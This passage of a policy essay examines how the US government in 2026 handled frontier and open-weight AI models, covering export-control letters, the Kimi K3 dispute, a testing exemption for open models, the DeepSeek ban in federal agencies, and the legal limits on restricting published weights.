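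An early analysis, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), concluded that Commerce had most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law allows the department to notify a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. The letter to Anthropic was unprecedented in breadth because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

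According to Anthropic, the government was concerned about reported ways to jailbreak the models. The company called the weaknesses minor and said other models shared them. If that is right, Commerce had little reason to act against Anthropic alone. Just Security notes speculation that officials had singled out the company, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. It adds that Commerce could have ended the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat and what a developer must do about it.

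The legal basis was also uncertain because a customer of a hosted model receives answers, while the weights stay on the operator's machines. BIS had twice advised companies that selling computing power was not an export, and a court might see little difference between that and hosted access to a model.

The ban on Fable had ended by 4 August, when *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported on the testing rules that followed the June order. While it lasted, the ban kept the two models from ordinary customers and allies as well as from potential attackers.

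### The dispute over Kimi K3

Open weights became the main subject of argument in July. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, four days after American and British government testers first published their evaluation of the model. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open-weight model so far. Even compressed to 4 bits each, its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, so storing them in memory would take at least 18 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most people who want to use K3 therefore have to go through a company that hosts it.

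American officials mainly complained about how Moonshot had built K3. The White House's Michael Kratsios accused the company of improperly extracting data from American models by distillation, in addition to his charge about illegal chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese developers if it found that they had stolen intellectual property through distillation, according to a Reuters report in the Hindustan Times. The chip and distillation accusations would be just as serious if Moonshot had kept K3 closed.

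On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. American exporters need a licence to supply the foreign companies on that list. Uren said the purpose was to protect investment in American frontier models. K3 had already shaken investors' confidence in the American lead and raised doubts about the billions of dollars going into data centres.

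Listing Moonshot would have made it harder for the company to buy American technology and train its next model. It would not have removed K3 from anyone's computer or, by itself, forbidden Americans to download the weights. Listing makes sense as a response to theft, but it would have come too late to address the risk that criminals might misuse K3.

The technology industry campaigned against restrictions. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, organised the public letter defending open weights, and Microsoft and dozens of other companies signed it. MacCarthy writes that the industry was responding to suggestions from some officials that they were about to impose export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation.

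No such restrictions followed in the next few months. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the Entity List over distillation. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, had warned of distillation "campaigns" and named six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). Anthropic took technical steps, such as preventing users from altering earlier parts of a conversation to draw out a model's reasoning.

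### The August exemption

On 4 August administration officials met leading AI companies at the White House to explain how testing under the June order would work. People familiar with the matter told Ramkumar that only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber capability would go to the government before release, and that American open-weight models would be exempt. The Straits Times reported that the government would not test Chinese open-weight models under the framework either.

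Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. But its exact terms are uncertain because officials had not released the framework and said they might never do so. Xinhua, relaying American reports, said that an exempt model might face review later if its capabilities jumped.

The programme was voluntary, but industry executives thought skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety problems emerged later. Anthropic's experience in June would have made that risk easy to imagine. Companies with somewhat weaker closed models, such as SpaceX and Meta, might not have to take part. The sources also thought developers and the White House could disagree about which models counted as state of the art.

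Testing closed models first partly follows the advice of NTIA, which thought closed models indicated what open-weight models would soon be able to do. But NTIA also wanted some models tested before their weights were published. Because published weights cannot be recalled, testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, yet the August exemption left open-weight models out.

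The government can still test open-weight models without the developer's help, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it cannot download the weights before everyone else can. It may be able to start testing earlier if the developer first offers the model as a hosted service. Even then, a bad result does not give it the power to stop the developer from releasing the weights.

Exempting Chinese models probably changed little, because a voluntary American programme had no obvious way to make Chinese developers take part. The exemption for American open-weight developers is harder to explain. Nvidia, for example, publishes open-weight models and has offices, staff and customers in the United States, so officials could have invited it to submit its models on the same terms as OpenAI.

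National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended the administration's approach at a security conference in Las Vegas. He said that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" to play and that regulation would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. His objection is reasonable if it concerns detailed rules about particular tests, because models change quickly. But it applies equally to open and closed models, so it does not explain why a voluntary programme should cover one kind and exempt the other.

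Bessent had proposed a more permanent arrangement, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American brokerage industry polices its own members. An independent body would review AI models, and companies would have a significant say in how it did so. It was unclear whether the June order's programme would include this arrangement.

### The DeepSeek order and what followed

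In October the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order requiring civilian agencies to stop buying products from DeepSeek, a Chinese model developer, and to remove them from their systems. The secretary had signed it on 24 July, during the dispute over K3. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek's technology. It does not cover national-security systems, which come under separate authorities.

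The secretary acted under a 2018 law on the security of the government's technology suppliers, after a recommendation from a council of federal agencies. Agencies received the order in July and had 60 days from its date to request an exception. That deadline passed on about 22 September, four weeks before the public notice, so an outside supplier with a product built on DeepSeek's model may not have known that it needed to ask an agency for help.

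DHS's reasons mostly concern dependence on a Chinese company. DeepSeek stores data on servers in China and collects personal details when people open accounts, and Chinese authorities might obtain whatever federal employees type. Researchers had also found serious flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. These reasons justify avoiding the company's app and hosted service, but they don't apply to an American contractor who runs the weights on a machine in Virginia and sends nothing to China.

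DHS also said that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", according to Reuters' *US bans Chinese AI DeepSeek from civilian government agency IT systems* (2026). That concern could apply to downloaded weights. But the supporting evidence IBTimes UK describes is research on the app, and flaws in an app do not show that the model's weights are unsafe. None of the reported reasons concerns what criminals or terrorists might do with DeepSeek's models, and removing the models from federal offices would not hinder such people.

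In their November report, the House chairmen recommended extending the ban to all Chinese-developed models, to federal contract work and to sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water. They also wanted to stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on these models, Yeni Şafak reported.

A White House official repeated the administration's support for open weights in general on 24 November, telling Reuters that its "clear and long-standing policy has been strong support" for them. The day before, Nvidia's board had reinstated Jensen Huang, who had resigned. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* cites people familiar with the matter who said Trump and Vice-President Vance had intervened on his behalf, partly because they saw him as the protector of American open-weight models.

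By then, Congress had several bills to consider, but even there the most immediate prospect of new restrictions concerned chips. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a proposed Senate amendment to the annual defence bill that would ban exports to China of some of the most powerful chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which a House committee had approved by 42 votes to 2 in January, would give Congress 30 days to block certain chip licences. A third proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would set federal safety standards for powerful models and generally let states enforce rules at least as protective.

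### Why the law reaches open weights poorly

Commerce could send Anthropic a letter because Anthropic could still withhold its model. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, generally do not apply to unclassified technology or software that is freely available to the public, so publishing most material removes it from their scope. BIS could try to require developers to get a licence before publishing, but it would need a new rule and would have to defend it in court.

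The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to a general control on weights. It created a new export category, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that the rule excluded models whose developers had made the weights public. A developer would have needed permission to send a controlled model's weights to a foreign customer, but could have published the same weights without it.

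That exclusion is sensible for models already in circulation, since requiring a licence for a file that anyone can download would burden honest companies without keeping the file from an enemy. It is much harder to defend for a frontier model that a developer is about to publish, because a control could work only before publication.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. BIS formally rescinded it in its November 2026 rule on rented chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA reported that BIS wrote that the older rule "has never been enforced". The withdrawal also removed the planned control on closed weights. Just Security had warned in June that without broader safety rules, Commerce might have to send private, one-off directives like the one to Anthropic.

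A Chinese developer that trains and publishes a model in China is largely beyond the reach of American law. Export controls govern what leaves the United States or what foreigners make with American technology, whereas an American who downloads Kimi K3 is bringing a file into the country. NTIA accepted that American limits on publication would leave the risks in place if other capable countries did not adopt similar limits.

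Officials can still put pressure on American companies that distribute models. NTIA suggested the government could require online platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites or limit who can download them. The government might also forbid American cloud companies to host a model as large as K3. Either measure would make the model much less convenient for ordinary Americans to use, but a determined attacker could still get the weights from a foreign site and rent machines abroad.

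Just Security published another objection to export controls on open models. To comply, developers would have to check who their users were, which would destroy the open access that defines such models. The controls would also do little about misuse by people in the United States, because the licence system would be aimed at foreigners.

The First Amendment's protection of free speech may also limit what the government can do. In the 1990s the computer scientist Daniel Bernstein challenged export licensing for encryption software. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that his source code was protected expression and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on publishing it. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent, but it gave opponents of controls an argument they still use.

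NTIA recorded arguments on both sides of whether the First Amendment protects publishing model weights. The Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued that weights convey information to a computer much as compiled software does, and that people who publish them have a protected interest in doing so. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has argued that the First Amendment gives no general right to distribute weights. Unlike the source code in Bernstein's case, which programmers can read to learn how a program works, a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in that way. A researcher might answer that publishing the weights is the best way to let other scientists check a claim about the model.

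No court decision on the question has come up in this debate. A rule limited to models that have shown a specific and serious danger would probably stand a better chance in court than a ban on every model above a certain size. But it would require evidence about each model before publication, and the August framework did not provide for collecting that evidence from open-weight developers.

### What each side wants, and what it stands to gain

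The signatories of Huang's letter urged the government to avoid "premature restrictions". They include Microsoft, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the data-analysis company Palantir. Huang argues that open-weight models help AI develop over the long term and improve its security. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July breach supports the claim about security. Huang's company also benefits from open models, because they create customers for chips beyond the few companies that train the leading closed models. Luther Lowe of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, says a crackdown would hurt small companies trying to compete with established ones.

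Anthropic refused to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory government tests for both open and closed models, and denies seeking a ban on open weights. He argues that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use publicly available information to make a biological weapon. Anthropic earns its money by selling access to closed models and would gain if customers had fewer open-weight alternatives, which is a reason to check his argument but doesn't make it wrong.

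The same test would also affect the two kinds of developer differently. If a closed model failed because users could get dangerous answers from it, the operator could add filters or restrict access and try again. An open-weight developer can't rely on filters, so a failure might leave it with no way to publish that model. Amodei is asking for one rule for everyone, but Huang can truthfully say that it would weigh more heavily on open models. Which of them is right about policy depends on whether open models pose enough extra danger to justify the extra burden. For a new and serious capability they probably do, because the developer can't correct a mistake after releasing the weights.

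MacCarthy's position is close to Amodei's, but he doesn't share Amodei's commercial interest. He thinks banning open models, foreign or domestic, would be a terrible idea. He also thinks the industry's campaign "overshot its mark" by treating the case against a ban as a case against any safety requirement. He would require developers of both open and closed models to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

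After K3's release, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works for OpenAI, made a different case against open weights, one that doesn't depend on their being unsafe. He called them "inherently decelerationist", because developers have less reason to invest in frontier models if others give away something similar. His employer, like Anthropic, sells access to closed models. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value, and recommends a mix of open and closed models so that tools for defence spread widely.

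Supporters of selective bans, including the House chairmen, accept open weights in principle but want to keep Chinese models out of sensitive places. Their argument is stronger for a government agency or a power company than for a retailer's customer-service assistant. Such bans also offer little protection against a criminal who uses a Chinese model at home.

The House chairmen also wanted the government to help build American competitors, and "Build the American Alternative" is the first recommendation in their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Uren considers this the best idea in the report, because American companies will keep turning to Chinese models until they have a good domestic choice. An essay in Just Security extends the argument to other countries. Most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train a frontier model, so they will adapt an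 open one, and it will be Chinese if American developers stop releasing open models.

The administration's support for American open-weight models has so far consisted mostly of public statements and the exemption from testing. A White House list of 15 technologies critical to national security did not include open-weight AI (Stan, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, 2026). In September a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

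A successful American programme would reduce dependence on China, but it could make misuse easier. If the government funded an open-weight model that beat China's best, anyone could download it, including attackers in China. The programme could limit that danger by testing its models before release and withholding any that crossed a threshold, though the administration has exempted other open-weight developers from this kind of testing.

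### Three explanations of the pattern

At least three reasons could explain why officials have restricted closed models and chips more than open weights. They may act where they can identify someone to give orders to. They may care more about competition with China than about misuse. Or they may have decided that current open-weight models are not dangerous enough to restrict. The table compares each explanation with the main decisions.

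| Decision | Officials act where they can command someone | Competition with China comes first | Open models are not yet dangerous enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Fits | Fits badly, because it hurt an American leader and cut off allies | Fits, if officials thought the two closed models more dangerous |
| No testing of American open-weight models | Does not fit | Fits | Fits in part |
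| No testing of Chinese open-weight models | Fits | Fits badly, because it spares a rival's models | Fits in part |
| No Entity List action over distillation by mid-October | Does not fit, because American suppliers would have to obey | Fits badly, unless diplomacy held officials back | Says little, because the complaint was theft |
| DeepSeek order for civilian agencies | Fits | Fits | Says little, because the reasons concerned data and flaws |
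| Limits on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Fits | Fits | Says little |

One explanation is that the government imposes restrictions where there is someone it can command. This fits the form of the restrictions well. Anthropic can turn off a model, a federal agency can delete software, and a chip seller can refuse an order, but nobody can withdraw weights that are already public. However, it can't explain why American open-weight developers are exempt, since the government could have asked them to submit models before publication. It also doesn't explain why officials threatened to put Moonshot on the Entity List and then held back, since American suppliers would have had to obey.

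The Action Plan and the House chairmen both presented American open models as a way to win customers and influence that would otherwise go to Chinese developers. That gives the administration a reason to spare Nvidia's models from testing. Competition with China also fits the charges against Moonshot, which concerned stolen work and illegal chips.

Although competition alone would seem to favour punishing Moonshot, officials may have held back to avoid damaging relations with Beijing. The August exemption came less than two months before a planned summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. Officials were similarly cautious in November, when they discussed a disclosure rule for Chinese models instead of new restrictions. Treasury and White House officials also had to consider the business interests of companies that use cheap models.

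NTIA said it did not restrict open weights in 2024 because there was not enough evidence that they were dangerous. The results of July 2026 gave some support to this view, as the joint British and American evaluation found Kimi K3 well below the leading closed models at cyber tasks. Officials could reasonably have concluded that the closed models needed attention first.

If that had been the whole reason, though, the August framework would not have needed to exempt open-weight models. It already applied only to models with state-of-the-art cyber capability, so the exemption makes a difference only for open-weight models that reach that level. Officials reportedly might later review an exempt model after a jump in capability, which weakens this objection because the administration may have meant to reconsider. But the White House repeated its strong support in November, after GLM-5.3 had built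 working attacks on Firefox, and gave no public sign that it had reassessed the danger.

The three explanations predict different responses if an American company prepares to release an open model that matches Mythos Preview at hacking. If officials act whenever there is someone they can give orders to, they would try to delay the release, as they did with Anthropic's models. If they put competition with China first, they would probably welcome the model as a rival to Kimi and GLM. If the administration exempted open models because it judged them not yet dangerous enough, it would test this one before anyone could download it.
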